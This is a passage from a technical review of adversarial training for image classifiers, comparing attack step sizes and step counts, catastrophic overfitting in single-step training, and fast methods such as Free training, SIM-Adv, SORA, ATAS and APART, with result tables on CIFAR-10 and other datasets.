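AutoAttack, the ensemble that Croce and Hein built around Auto-PGD, counts an image as correct only if every attack in the ensemble fails. The 37.74% accuracy under AutoAttack in the last column is probably an error, because plain PGD reduces the same network's accuracy to 36.20%. *TAET* concludes from that column that a larger step can notably improve robustness. If the 37.74% figure is excluded, tripling the step size changed robust accuracy by about a point at most.

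In all these sweeps, a smaller step also shortened the total distance the attack could move. The same confound made small steps look weak when Rajhans and Khawarev attacked fixed networks. These results show that a training attack's steps can be too small for the number it takes, but not that small steps would still do worse if the attack could take enough of them.

### More steps of the same size

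Other experiments add steps at a fixed step size, which shows how much of a gain can come from the number of steps alone.

Wang and colleagues trained the same small CIFAR-10 network with ten to forty steps of ε/6. The networks were about equally robust, although training with forty steps takes nearly four times as much computation as training with ten. They point out that twelve steps are enough to cross the box from any starting point. Ten are nearly enough, since under the constant-sign assumption only one pixel in six would stop short, and the average shortfall across all pixels would be less than 3% of ε.

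The last three rows of Gowal and colleagues' table also have a constant step size. Going from eight steps to ten raised robust accuracy by 0.75 points, and going from ten to sixteen raised it by another 0.51, for about 55% more computation. The second gain is small but may be real, since it is about twice the variation between identical training runs. With the extra images, going from ten steps to sixteen raised robust accuracy by 0.46 points. A gain of half a point is consistent with both the main text, which says that using more than the standard ten steps brought no significant improvement, and the appendix, which concludes that stronger attacks yield more robust networks, with diminishing returns.

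The larger jump in that table, of 2.14 points between four and eight steps, is harder to attribute because the step size shrank by 29% while travel grew by 43%, and either change could have helped. By the same arithmetic, the share of pixels that stop short would fall from 37.5% to 11%. An attack with eight steps of 1.25/255 would have separated the two effects, because it halves the step size of the four-step attack and leaves its travel unchanged. But the recipe's minimum step size was 0.007, or about 1.8/255.

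*TAET* tried a wider range, from five steps to forty.

| Steps | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78.86% | 22.70% | 19.77% |
| 10 | 74.25% | 35.11% | 31.17% |
| 20 | 73.27% | 36.62% | 31.36% |
| 30 | 73.24% | 37.55% | 33.17% |
| 40 | 73.89% | 36.43% | 32.20% |

Going from five steps to ten raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 11.4 points. Above ten, accuracy rose and fell by a point or two, and was slightly lower with forty steps than with thirty. An epoch took 54 seconds with five steps, 85 with ten and 270 with forty. The paper recommends ten as a compromise.

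The jump at ten steps doesn't prove that five steps are always too few, because the steps in this table may have been smaller than the paper's usual 2/255. The ten-step row matches the 1/255 row of the paper's step-size ablation in every column. If the whole table used steps of 1/255, the five-step attack could move a pixel by at most 5/255, less than two-thirds of the budget, and the network trained against a much smaller box. Gowal and colleagues' results make this explanation more plausible. Their four-step attack had travel of 1.25ε, the same as five steps of 2/255, and the network trained on it was only 2.9 points less robust than the ten-step network.

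Adding steps also tends to lower accuracy on clean images. In *TAET*, clean accuracy fell by 4.6 points between five and ten steps. In Gowal and colleagues' experiment, it fell by about 2 points between four and sixteen steps, although repeated runs of the ten-step network varied by 1.2 points. Part of the gain in robustness may therefore come from trading away clean accuracy, and other ways of making that trade need less computation. When Gowal and colleagues kept ten steps but raised the training budget from 8/255 to 8.8/255, robust accuracy at the original budget rose to 51.65% and clean accuracy fell to 82.13%. This improved robustness more than six extra attack steps did, without adding computation.

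CLIP is a model that matches images with text. *TeCoA*, a method for making its image encoder robust, originally used two PGD steps, ten epochs and the SGD optimiser, with a budget of 1/255. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), Schlarmann and colleagues got better results with ten steps, two epochs and the AdamW optimiser, and the paper's own experiments confirmed the improvement. By the rule that training with N attack steps takes N + 1 times as much compute as ordinary training, the original recipe takes as much compute as 30 ordinary epochs and the new one as much as 22. The new recipe gives better results with less compute, but because the optimiser and the number of epochs also changed, this comparison can't show how much the eight extra attack steps contributed.

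### Whether a better attack trains a better network

The case for smaller steps rests on the assumption that an attack that finds a higher loss also makes better training data. *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer* (2020) supports this assumption with an experiment in which backtracking line search sets each step size of a ten-step attack. If a step doesn't raise the loss by enough, the search shrinks the step and tries again.

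In the usual form of this check, the loss must rise by at least a set share r of what a linear approximation predicts. Ignoring clipping, the earlier lower bound on the gain from a sign step implies that a step is certain to pass if

$$\alpha \le \frac{2(1-r)\,\|g\|_1}{C}.$$

The line search can therefore take long steps where the loss is nearly linear and shorter ones where curvature would make a long step less effective. Against a network trained on ordinary PGD, it lowered robust accuracy by over 1.2 points more than a constant step did. Networks trained with the line search were also more robust. However, the two kinds of training don't use the same amount of compute, because each rejected step needs at least one more forward pass. The total distance the attack moves also varies from image to image.

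Other results count against the assumption. Zhang and colleagues argue that the last few PGD steps can push an image so far past the decision boundary that it lands among images of another class, which makes the training data hard to fit. When they stopped the attack early, clean accuracy improved and robust accuracy stayed competitive, even though the training images had a lower loss than full PGD would have produced.

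Wang and colleagues found that the best attack also depends on the stage of training. They compared training attacks with steps of ε/4 and ε/8 at epochs 10, 60 and 100 of a 120-epoch run. At epoch 10, both easily found perturbations with c close to zero, but by epoch 60 this was much harder. They then replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 epochs and used PGD with steps of ε/4 for the rest. The final network was significantly more robust than one trained on PGD throughout. The later PGD attack also worked better against it, with more than 35% of training images reaching a c below 0.1, up from less than 30%.

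This experiment replaced small steps with the largest possible step for a sixth of the training run, and the network became more robust with less computation. Training on FGSM for longer is riskier, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw a sudden loss of linearity after about 23 epochs.

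## Evidence from single-step training: what goes wrong when the step is too large

FGSM training is the opposite extreme from training with small steps, because it uses the whole perturbation budget in a single step. The MNIST network that Liu and colleagues trained this way in 2019 classified 98.65% of FGSM test images correctly but only 2.16% of BIM(10) images. For their Fashion-MNIST network, accuracy fell from 90.05% to 6.68%. Both networks were more accurate on clean images than any other network in the comparison, so neither their clean accuracy nor their accuracy under the training attack revealed this weakness.

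Single-step training can work, though. Wong and colleagues trained small MNIST networks for the same budget of 0.3, using one step of 1.25ε from a random starting point. These networks reached 88.77% accuracy under PGD, against 89.90% for networks trained with forty PGD steps. At a budget of 0.1, a solver could compute the exact robustness of both kinds of network, 96.8% and 96.7%, so the single-step networks were robust at that budget and hadn't just withstood a weak test attack.

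### How a network can beat one long step

Let k be the fraction of the step taken along the straight line from a clean image (k = 0) to its FGSM version (k = 1), which is the image used in training. Suppose the loss along this line is 2k at first. Training only measures the loss at k = 1, and the network could lower it there by flattening the loss to 0.5k along the whole line, which would also protect it against shorter perturbations. Or it could bend the loss into 4k(1 − k), which is zero at both ends and rises to 1 in the middle.

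The bent curve has a lower training loss than the flat one, 0 instead of 0.5, but its maximum loss is twice as high. A two-step BIM attack stops at this maximum, halfway along the line, where the slope is zero, while FGSM steps past it. The slope at the clean image is now 4, twice its original value, and the slope at k = 1 is −4, so the gradients at the two ends point in opposite directions. FGSM never produces a training image from the middle of the line, so training does nothing to lower the loss there.

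Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, found this pattern in real networks and called it decision boundary distortion. Let S be the set of images that a network f classifies correctly both before and after the full FGSM step, and let s be the sign of the loss gradient. Their measure of distortion is the share of S that the network misclassifies somewhere in between:

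$$d = \frac{\big|\{x \in S : f(x + k\varepsilon s) \neq y \ \text{for some } 0<k<1\}\big|}{|S|}.$$

They estimated it by testing 100 points on each line. Their CIFAR-10 network trained for 200 epochs at a budget of 8/255, with single steps of 1.25ε from a random start. Distortion appeared at epoch 22, when accuracy under seven-step PGD also collapsed. Distortion disappeared and robustness returned around epoch 45, but robustness collapsed again after about epoch 72 and never recovered. During this second collapse, the average PGD perturbation shrank, which suggests that perturbations no longer had to reach the edge of the budget. The squared length of the input gradient rose to about 35 times its earlier level. Networks trained with two-step PGD never showed distortion.

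Single-step networks finished with 0.1% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 95.1% under FGSM, higher than their 84.5% on clean images. FGSM uses the true label to compute the gradient, so its perturbation can reveal the label to a network that has learned to recognise the perturbation. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares such perturbations to the trigger in a backdoor attack, a pattern that a network has learned to associate with a particular class.

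Kim and colleagues attribute the collapse of single-step training to the step's fixed length rather than its direction. To test this, they kept the FGSM direction but checked several points along it for each image, and trained on the nearest one that fooled the network. Training no longer collapsed. When they instead gave every image the same step length, equal to the average from the successful run at that epoch, training collapsed again. A step length that is acceptable on average can therefore still be too long for some images.

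### Does the distortion cause the collapse?

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, restarted an FGSM run just before its collapse and tested the network batch by batch. Between batches 140 and 392, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell to zero, while FGSM perturbations of every length lost their effect. Only after batch 392 did short FGSM perturbations become more harmful than long ones, with the worst accuracy at about 20% of the full length. In this run, the network lost its robustness before it became more vulnerable to short FGSM perturbations than to long ones, so this distortion looks more like a late stage of the collapse than its cause.

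They also trained a network on a one-step version of DeepFool, an attack that estimates the distance to the decision boundary and sets its step length from that estimate. This network collapsed too, but over about thirty epochs instead of one, and without a distorted boundary. Its training perturbations became shorter until they stopped working. Training can therefore fail without a long fixed step, though much more slowly.

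Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, found no reduction in training loss around the moment of collapse, although the toy example also suggests that the network collapses because doing so lowers its training loss. Pan trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM on CIFAR-10 and saved both its weights and a running average of them every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, the network's accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% and its clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, but the averaged weights stayed robust.

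Pan then tested networks on the straight line in weight space between the average and the current weights. On the lines from after the collapse, PGD accuracy fell by 69% to 77% of its value, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level and was no lower at the collapsed end. On this account, the network drifts into the collapse because the training loss hardly changes along the way, so training doesn't correct the drift. This is compatible with the bent curve, as long as the loss at k = 1 stays about the same while the loss in the middle of the curve rises.

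Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced the collapse even in a small network with a single layer of four filters. One filter had turned into an edge detector, which strongly amplifies small random noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the cosine between gradients at nearby points from 0.08 to 0.71, about what it had been before the collapse.

### The step-size test in *Fast is better than free*

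Wong and colleagues looked for the best step size for single-step training on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. They started each attack at a random point in the box and tried step sizes from 1/255 to 16/255, training for 30 epochs with three random seeds per setting. Robust accuracy rose with the step size up to 10/255, then stopped improving, and fell to 0% with steps larger than 11/255.

The attack takes only one step, so a smaller step reduces the total distance it can move and makes it weaker. This result is therefore not evidence against small steps in attacks that take many. By the earlier arithmetic for random starts, a step of 1/255 leaves pixels on average only 0.12ε from their original values in the direction of their gradient's sign, and about 6% of pixels reach the edge that their gradient points to. The network then trains mostly on random noise. The table shows the same quantities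 for the three step sizes whose accuracies the paper reports.

| Step size | Pixels that reach the edge | Average position | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 50% | 0.75ε | 44.01% |
| 10/255 | 62.5% | 0.86ε | 46.06% |
| 16/255 | 100% | 1.00ε | 0.00% |

A longer step makes the attack stronger, but training collapses if the step is too long. An attack with several steps could reach the edge of the l-infinity ball without following one gradient so far. Seven-step PGD training with the same speed-ups reached 50.69% robust accuracy, but took 68.8 minutes, compared with 12.2 for single-step training. The sweep shows that a single step should be fairly long, but it did not test how an attack should divide the same distance among many steps.

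Without the random start, a step of 8/255 from the original image gave 0.00% robust accuracy. Wong and colleagues suggested that FGSM training fails because it produces only perturbations at the corners of the box, so the network never trains on anything in between. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by pushing every perturbation from ten-step PGD out to a corner before training on it. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so a network can train well on corners alone if an iterative attack chooses them.

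Their own explanation is that the random start shortens the perturbation. With a step of 10/255, the root-mean-square change per pixel is about 7/255, because the random start moves some pixels in the direction opposite to the step. So they tried FGSM with no random start and a step of 7/255. With early stopping, it reached 45.35%, close to the 45.60% with the random start and nine points above the 36.35% for FGSM with the full step of 8/255.

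But the random start must do more than shorten the perturbation. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli kept the random start but stopped clipping the perturbation back into the box. For a step of ε, this raises the root-mean-square change from 0.82ε to 1.15ε, which is larger than plain FGSM's. Yet robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 43.57% to 47.56%, and training stayed stable up to a budget of 11/255 instead of 8/255. *N-FGSM*, which adds noise and skips clipping, still collapses at larger budgets, according to *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024).

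### A limit that moves with the training run

The best step size of 1.25ε didn't work in other settings. When Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained for 200 epochs instead of 30, with a different learning-rate schedule, the random-start method collapsed once the step exceeded ε at a budget of 8/255, and once it exceeded ε/2 at a budget of 16/255. The largest usable step was therefore 8/255 in pixel units at both budgets. This fits the earlier argument from curvature that a rule about step size may be more reliable than a rule about the number of steps, although two budgets are weak evidence.

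Without a random start, steps of 7/255 worked in the 30-epoch runs with early stopping, but the 200-epoch runs at 8/255 were stable only with steps of 5/255 or less. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli point out that such short steps also give a worse network, because it trains against a smaller box than the one it faces in tests.

How large a step training tolerates also depends on the data. On CIFAR-100, *ZeroGrad* (2021) reports 0.00% robust accuracy for a single step of 1.25ε from a random start and 23.78% for a step of ε. Even within one dataset, some images tolerate larger steps than others. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) studied a method that carries each image's perturbation over from one epoch to the next, and split the training set by the size of the images' gradients. With large steps, training collapsed on the images with large gradients but not on those with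 small ones.

Whether training collapses also depends partly on the random seed. In a control experiment in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), the same FGSM-based recipe collapsed on one of three seeds and reached 49.34% under AutoAttack on the other two. A single successful run therefore doesn't prove that a step size is safe.

### Starting from a network that is already robust

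All of these networks started from random weights. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) instead started with a Swin transformer (an image network) that had already been adversarially trained on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. They fine-tuned it on smaller datasets, using either plain FGSM with a step of ε or seven-step PGD with steps of ε/4.

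FGSM fine-tuning was stable at the usual budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. Averaged over five datasets and four ways of fine-tuning, it was less robust than PGD fine-tuning by 0.39 points at 4/255 and 1.39 points at 8/255, and took about a quarter of the time. Random starts did not help. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch with FGSM at 8/255 did collapse, but its architecture differs from that of the fine-tuned models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the robust starting point.

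The number of weights that fine-tuning could change made a large difference. Linear probing trains only the final layer, BitFit trains the bias terms and the final layer, and Adapter inserts small new layers and trains them and the final layer. The table gives the highest accuracy at any epoch under ten-step PGD on Caltech256, an object-recognition dataset.

| Weights trained | Largest stable budget | FGSM and PGD at 8/255 | FGSM and PGD at 16/255 |
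|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8/255 | 50.13%, 50.42% | 24.45%, 34.45% |
| Adapter | 12/255 | 56.86%, 57.78% | 26.87%, 37.14% |
| BitFit | 16/255 | 55.50%, 57.42% | 24.14%, 35.36% |
| Linear probing | 32/255, the largest tested | 52.30%, 53.43% | 27.23%, 31.07% |

Zhao and Bagchi suggest that restricting the trainable weights acts as regularisation. This would make sense if a network has to change its internal features to make the loss nonlinear between the clean image and the FGSM image, because linear probing leaves those features fixed.

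But a step can be too large without causing a collapse. At 16/255, BitFit training with FGSM stayed stable but still ended 11 points behind PGD, a slightly larger gap than for the two methods that collapsed. With linear probing at 32/255, FGSM reached 5.01% and PGD 10.88%. Zhao and Bagchi found that as the budget grew, the two attacks' perturbations became less alike and FGSM's became weaker. So a single large step may trigger a collapse, and it produces weaker training examples even when it doesn't.

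### Can training with several steps collapse?

It can, at least with two steps. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared one-, two- and ten-step training on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, with five seeds for each setting and no random start. They used step sizes of ε, ε/2 and ε/5, respectively. The table gives the average accuracy under 50-step PGD and its standard deviation over the seeds.

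| Dataset and budget | One step | Two steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.02 ± 0.04% | 48.43 ± 0.40% | 50.04 ± 0.79% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 0.00 ± 0.00% | 9.92 ± 14.00% | 33.24 ± 0.52% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 0.04 ± 0.05% | 47.28 ± 0.26% | 52.08 ± 0.49% |
| SVHN, 12/255 | 0.00 ± 0.00% | 14.30 ± 13.34% | 38.32 ± 0.38% |

The two-step results with steps of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 6/255 on SVHN have a large spread, which suggests that training collapsed for some seeds but not others. Two-step training with steps of 4/255 was stable on both datasets, and so was single-step training with steps of up to 6/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on SVHN. Every result is therefore consistent with a limit on the size of each step, between 6/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and between 4/255 and 6/255 on SVHN, whether the attack takes one step or two.

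That pattern could be a coincidence, because budget and step size changed together. A fairer test would keep the budget at 16/255 and compare two steps of 8/255 with four steps of 4/255. Still, other experiments fit the pattern. Kim and colleagues trained with two steps of 4/255 for 200 epochs without a collapse. On ImageNet, with a budget of 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran each of two methods once. Their network had 20.6% robust accuracy after FGSM training with steps of 6/255, but only 0.1% after random-start training with steps of 7.5/255.

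Recent papers describe collapse as less common with several steps, but don't rule it out. Teymourian and colleagues call it more prevalent in single-step training, and *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* found no trigger-like overfitting in its PGD-trained networks. A result from Pan suggests some caution about attacks with very few steps, even small ones. After the FGSM-trained network collapsed, its accuracy under three steps of 2/255 rose to 86%, although ten-step PGD broke it. If a non-robust network can withstand a three-step attack, training on three-step attacks can't guarantee robustness.

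In these experiments, two steps of 4/255 are thus short enough to prevent the collapse in ordinary CIFAR-10 training from scratch at 8/255. This result gives an upper limit on the step size but doesn't measure how much a network gains from steps well below it. Going from two steps of 4/255 to ten steps of 1.6/255 raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 points on SVHN, but also doubled the total travel.

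## Training methods that use large or adaptive steps

If steps much smaller than 4/255 add little on CIFAR-10, a few fairly large steps should train a robust network with little compute. Several training methods rely on this idea, so their results test it indirectly.

### SIM-Adv: one attack step per epoch

In 2020, Liu and colleagues based a method called SIM-Adv on their measurements of attack strength. They took their flat curves as a reason to use large steps. Because an attack causes most of its errors well before its last step, they also concluded that many of the intermediate images, which BIM training normally discards, are good enough to train on.

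Instead of running a whole attack before each weight update, SIM-Adv spreads one attack over many epochs:

1. In the first epoch, it moves each image by one gradient-sign step of size ε/n1, trains on the result and saves it.
2. In each later epoch, it takes one more step from the saved image, using the current weights, and trains on the new result.
3. After n2 epochs, it returns to the original images and starts again.

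On CIFAR-10, the paper uses SIM(2, 10), which takes steps of 4/255 and resets every ten epochs. A pixel can reach the edge of its budget by the second epoch, so only one epoch in ten trains against a box smaller than the full budget. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it uses SIM(10, 20), where a pixel needs ten epochs to reach the edge, so nine epochs in every twenty train against a smaller box. The paper recommends making n2 larger than n1 because with SIM(10, 10), a pixel could be at the edge in only one epoch out of ten.

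The table compares SIM-Adv with BIM training and with "free" adversarial training, which is explained below. The test attack was BIM(4, 20) on CIFAR-10 and BIM(10, 40) on the other two datasets.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under BIM | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SIM(2, 10) | 77.21% | 43.69% | 26,692 |
| CIFAR-10 | BIM(4, 7) | 80.83% | 46.77% | 111,373 |
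| CIFAR-10 | Free, 8 replays | 73.96% | 38.68% | 25,924 |
| MNIST | SIM(10, 20) | 99.00% | 92.55% | 293 |
| MNIST | BIM(10, 30) | 99.01% | 93.83% | 867 |
| MNIST | Free, 10 replays | 98.72% | 1.56% | 235 |
| Fashion-MNIST | SIM(10, 20) | 88.96% | 65.93% | 391 |
| Fashion-MNIST | BIM(10, 30) | 86.19% | 69.71% | 1,159 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Free, 10 replays | 89.45% | 7.39% | 309 |

On CIFAR-10, SIM-Adv cut training time by 76% but lowered robust accuracy by 3.1 points. The time saving is roughly as expected, since each weight update takes two passes through the network instead of eight.

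This is weak evidence for a step-size limit, because SIM-Adv differs from BIM(4, 7) training in several ways. Its steps are twice as long and add up to 5ε over a cycle instead of 1.75ε. The weights also change for a whole epoch between steps, so each saved perturbation was partly made for an older network. The 3.1-point drop could come from the longer steps or from the outdated perturbations, and the greater total step length could be partly offsetting a larger drop. A direct test would be to run SIM-Adv with several step sizes and the same total step length.

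The SIM-Adv paper tried two step sizes on each dataset, the one from the corresponding BIM training and one twice as long, and reported only the best combination of n1 and n2. That combination used the longer step on CIFAR-10 but the shorter one on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The paper's guideline of using large steps therefore didn't hold on the latter two datasets, although the difference may have been small.

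Liu and colleagues also tested only with FGSM, BIM and PGD, using at most forty steps, which is mild by current standards. The true robust accuracies are probably lower than reported, and a stronger attack could change the gap between SIM-Adv and BIM training.

### Free adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues reduced the computation needed for adversarial training by using the same backward pass to compute gradients for the weights and the image, which takes almost no more computation than the weight gradient alone. Their method, free training, uses the weight gradient to update the weights and the image gradient to move the perturbation by a full step of ε. It then clips the perturbation to [-ε, ε].

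One backward pass gives only one attack step, so the method trains on the same batch m times in a row. It divides the number of epochs by m to keep the total computation about the same as in ordinary training. It doesn't reset the perturbation between batches, so the first replay of each batch uses perturbations made for other images. The share of weight updates that use perturbations adapted to the current images is therefore only half with m = 2, but rises to seven-eighths with m = 8.

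This may partly explain why more replays helped. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under twenty-step PGD rose from 33.92% with two replays to 41.15% with four and 46.82% with eight, then fell slightly to 46.31% with ten. A network trained with seven PGD steps of ε/4 reached 45.84% and took about seven times as long to train. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 25.88% with eight replays and 22.76% with seven-step PGD training.

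Free training worked with steps of 8/255, the same size that made plain FGSM training collapse. Wong and colleagues point out that it still isn't fast in absolute terms, because the CIFAR-10 run takes over ten hours.

On MNIST, however, Liu and colleagues trained a network with their own implementation of the method, and it classified 95.94% of FGSM images correctly but only 1.56% of BIM(10, 40) images. They attribute this to the limited set of perturbations that full-size steps can produce. Apart from clipping to the valid brightness range, a pixel that starts at its original value and always moves by ε can only differ from that value by −ε, 0 or ε, so the network never trains on most of the box.

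But Free training worked on CIFAR-10, where the same three positions are the only ones available. The authors attribute the difference to the step growing from ε/10 on MNIST to ε/4 on CIFAR-10. This contradicts their description of Free training, in which every step uses the whole budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiment also counts against the explanation, since their network trained well on perturbations that an iterative attack had pushed to the corners of the box.

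The MNIST result looks more like catastrophic overfitting. Step size can't be the whole cause, because Free training's steps were only 0.3, and Wong and colleagues trained robust MNIST networks with single steps of 0.375 from a random start. The result comes from a single reimplementation, so the training settings might also have caused the failure.

### Epsilon overfitting

Teymourian and colleagues examined what a collapsed network has learned by varying the FGSM step length at test time. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained on FGSM at 8/255, was 38.17% accurate at a step of 3/255, 91.33% at 5/255 and 58.07% at 9/255. PGD with a budget of only 3/255 reduced its accuracy to 0.19%. They call this epsilon overfitting, because the network resists perturbations of some lengths but not others, and a shorter perturbation can do more damage than a longer one. This pattern reflects the same bend in the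 loss that Kim and colleagues found between clean images and their FGSM versions.

To detect the bend early, the authors measure how well two gradients align:

$$\text{PertAlign} = \cos\big(\nabla_x L(x'),\; \nabla_x L(x'+\delta)\big),$$

where x' is the random starting point and δ is the attack step. The attack already computes the first gradient, and the weight update gives the second if its backward pass continues as far as the image. In one FGSM run, PertAlign began to fall at around batch 3775, about fifty batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. The gradient cosine that Andriushchenko and Flammarion use fell at the same time, but it needs extra passes through the network.

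### How SORA sets the step

SORA, the training method in the same paper, uses the two gradients to estimate the best length for a single step. Let g be the gradient at the start of the step, p its signs and g' the gradient at the end. Along the step, the loss has a slope of ‖g‖₁ at the start and p·g' at the end. If v is the second slope divided by the first and the loss is quadratic, the loss peaks at

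$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1-v}, \qquad v = \frac{p^{\top}g'}{\|g\|_1}.$$

If the slope has halved by the end of the step, the peak is twice as far from the start as the step went. In the earlier example, 4k(1 − k), the slope reverses completely, from 4 to −4, so v is −1 and the rule halves the step, which puts it exactly at the peak. If v is 1 or more, the loss doesn't bend downwards and SORA uses its maximum step of 2ε.

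In practice, SORA uses a rougher version that replaces α in the numerator with a constant, 0.02 (about 5/255), keeps a running average of v and applies the result to the next batch. It also draws a separate step for each coordinate, uniformly between 0 and α*, to vary the perturbations more. When α* is at its maximum, the step therefore moves each coordinate by ε on average. SORA doesn't clip the result back into the budget, so the root-mean-square change in this case, including the random start, is about 1.29ε.

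With these constants and a budget of 8/255, SORA starts to shorten the step once the slope at its end falls below about 68% of the slope at its start. Below that threshold, SORA responds weakly because the numerator is fixed. If the loss is quadratic and peaks at a distance a, then 1 − v is α*/(2a), because the average coordinate moves by α*/2. α* therefore settles at √(2 × 0.02 × a) instead of a. If the curvature doubles and a halves, SORA shortens its step by only 29%.

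### SORA under a stronger test

Teymourian and colleagues compared SORA with other methods under AutoAttack, using three seeds for most settings. The table shows their results for a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, with a budget of 8/255. It includes ATAS, the method from *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*. The second column is the number of passes per batch times the number of epochs, counting a forward and a backward pass together as one.

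| Training method | Passes per image | CIFAR-10 | PathMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 60 | 42.48 ± 0.23% | 1.03 ± 0.68% |
| Free, 8 replays, steps of 8/255 | 80 | 42.23 ± 0.13% | 31.62 ± 5.77% |
| *N-FGSM*, step 8/255 | 60 | 43.95 ± 0.23% | 1.90 ± 0.77% |
| ATAS, a different step for each image | 60 | 37.25 ± 0.40% | 0.94 ± 0.71% |
| SORA | 60 | 43.83 ± 0.31% | 35.54 ± 1.55% |
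| PGD, two steps of 4/255 | 90 | 42.30 ± 0.32% | 40.84 ± 0.23% |
| PGD, ten steps of 2/255 | 330 | 46.15 ± 0.19% | 50.70 ± 0.53% |

On CIFAR-10, SORA is no more robust than N-FGSM, which uses a fixed step. This is unsurprising, because SORA almost always used its maximum step there. On PathMNIST, where the loss is more curved, SORA didn't collapse, unlike most of the other single-step methods.

In an ablation on PathMNIST, nearly all of SORA's benefit came from adapting the step length. The full method had 45.56% accuracy under ten-step PGD, compared with 17.23% without the adaptive length and 34.08% with the step clamped. The SORA paper stresses the value of varied perturbations, but removing the random step for each coordinate lowered accuracy only to 45.35%, a difference much smaller than the variation between seeds.

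SORA's adaptive rule also needs a suitable constant. When the constant was raised from 0.02 to 0.05, SORA shortened its step only after the slope had fallen by about 80%, and accuracy under PGD on PathMNIST dropped to 19.90%. The same change made no clear difference on CIFAR-10.

The SORA paper describes its method as the only fast one that consistently matches or beats the best alternatives, but its tables contain exceptions. On PathMNIST with a SENet-18, a network that reweights its internal channels, SORA averaged 34.76% accuracy under AutoAttack, while ELLE, a slower method that penalises non-linearity in the loss, averaged 39.88%. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a wide residual network reached 14.31% with SORA and 16.58% with N-FGSM.

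### A different step for each image

SORA uses the same maximum step for a whole batch. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* instead sets a step for each image, because it found that images with large gradients were the first to develop a distorted loss. Its method, ATAS, keeps a running average of the squared l2 norm of each image's gradient. If r is the square root of that average, the step is

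$$\alpha = \frac{\gamma}{c+r}.$$

The comparison above used c = 0.01 and γ = 2cε. With these settings, an image with r = 0.01 gets a step of ε, and one with r = 0.03 gets a step of ε/2.

The paper first added this rule to ordinary FGSM training from a random start. With the rule, a wide residual network trained without collapsing at an average step of 10.8/255, longer than the fixed step of 8/255 in the comparison run. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that a safe average step length can still be too long for some images.

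However, gradient size is a questionable guide to the best step. At a given curvature, the quadratic rule behind SORA uses a longer step when the gradient is larger, while ATAS uses a shorter one. The two rules agree only if curvature grows faster than the gradient from one image to the next. That may be true of the images that collapse first, but ATAS would use a needlessly weak attack on an image whose loss is steep and nearly linear.

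In the later comparison, ATAS had the lowest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, despite a high clean accuracy of 87.25%, and it collapsed on PathMNIST. When Teymourian and colleagues raised the CIFAR-10 budget to 16/255, ATAS's accuracy under ten-step PGD fell to 8.86%, compared with 29.23% for N-FGSM.

Like SIM-Adv, the full version of ATAS carries each perturbation into the next epoch, so its results give some indirect evidence of how SIM-Adv would perform under AutoAttack. But the two methods choose their steps very differently, so the weak result for ATAS may not apply to SIM-Adv.

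### Steps that change during training

Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) observe in *Overfitting or Underfitting?* that adversarial training improves the network but never the attack. They took perturbations generated during FGSM training and tested them on a separate, robust network. At epoch 21, when the FGSM-trained network lost its robustness, the perturbations became about as weak as random noise.

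APART makes the step size a trainable parameter. Each update adjusts the weights to lower the loss and the attack to raise it. Ignoring second-order terms, the gradient for the step size is the slope of the loss at the end of the step. The step therefore grows if the loss is still rising there and shrinks if the loss has passed a peak. SORA responds to the same signal. APART also uses a penalty to keep the steps from growing too large.

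APART also learns a starting perturbation for each image and perturbs the inputs of the network's internal blocks, with a separate step size for each block. A single backward pass provides the gradients for all of them. On CIFAR-10, a PreActResNet-18 trained with APART had 49.30% accuracy under twenty-step PGD, while one trained with ten-step PGD had 47.43%. An epoch took 29 seconds with APART and 133 seconds with ten-step PGD.

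Li and colleagues don't report a version with fixed step sizes, so it is hard to know how much the learned steps contributed. Accuracy fell to 46.35% without the perturbations inside the network and to 48.40% without the learned starting points. Their other gradient attack, C&W, was weaker than PGD on every CIFAR network they tested, so it doesn't provide a stricter check.

The learned steps for the first two layers shrank after epoch 10, while those for deeper layers kept growing. Only the first layer's step acts on the image itself, so the growth in deeper layers isn't evidence about ordinary pixel steps. The decrease in the first layer's step suggests a step size that works well early in training may be too large later.

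Li and colleagues also measured how much more a twenty-step PGD attack raised the loss than the five-step attack used in training, and this gap kept growing as training continued. This matters for the recommendation to train with about five steps, because an attack that is nearly strong enough early in training may be less adequate later.

### One limit or many?

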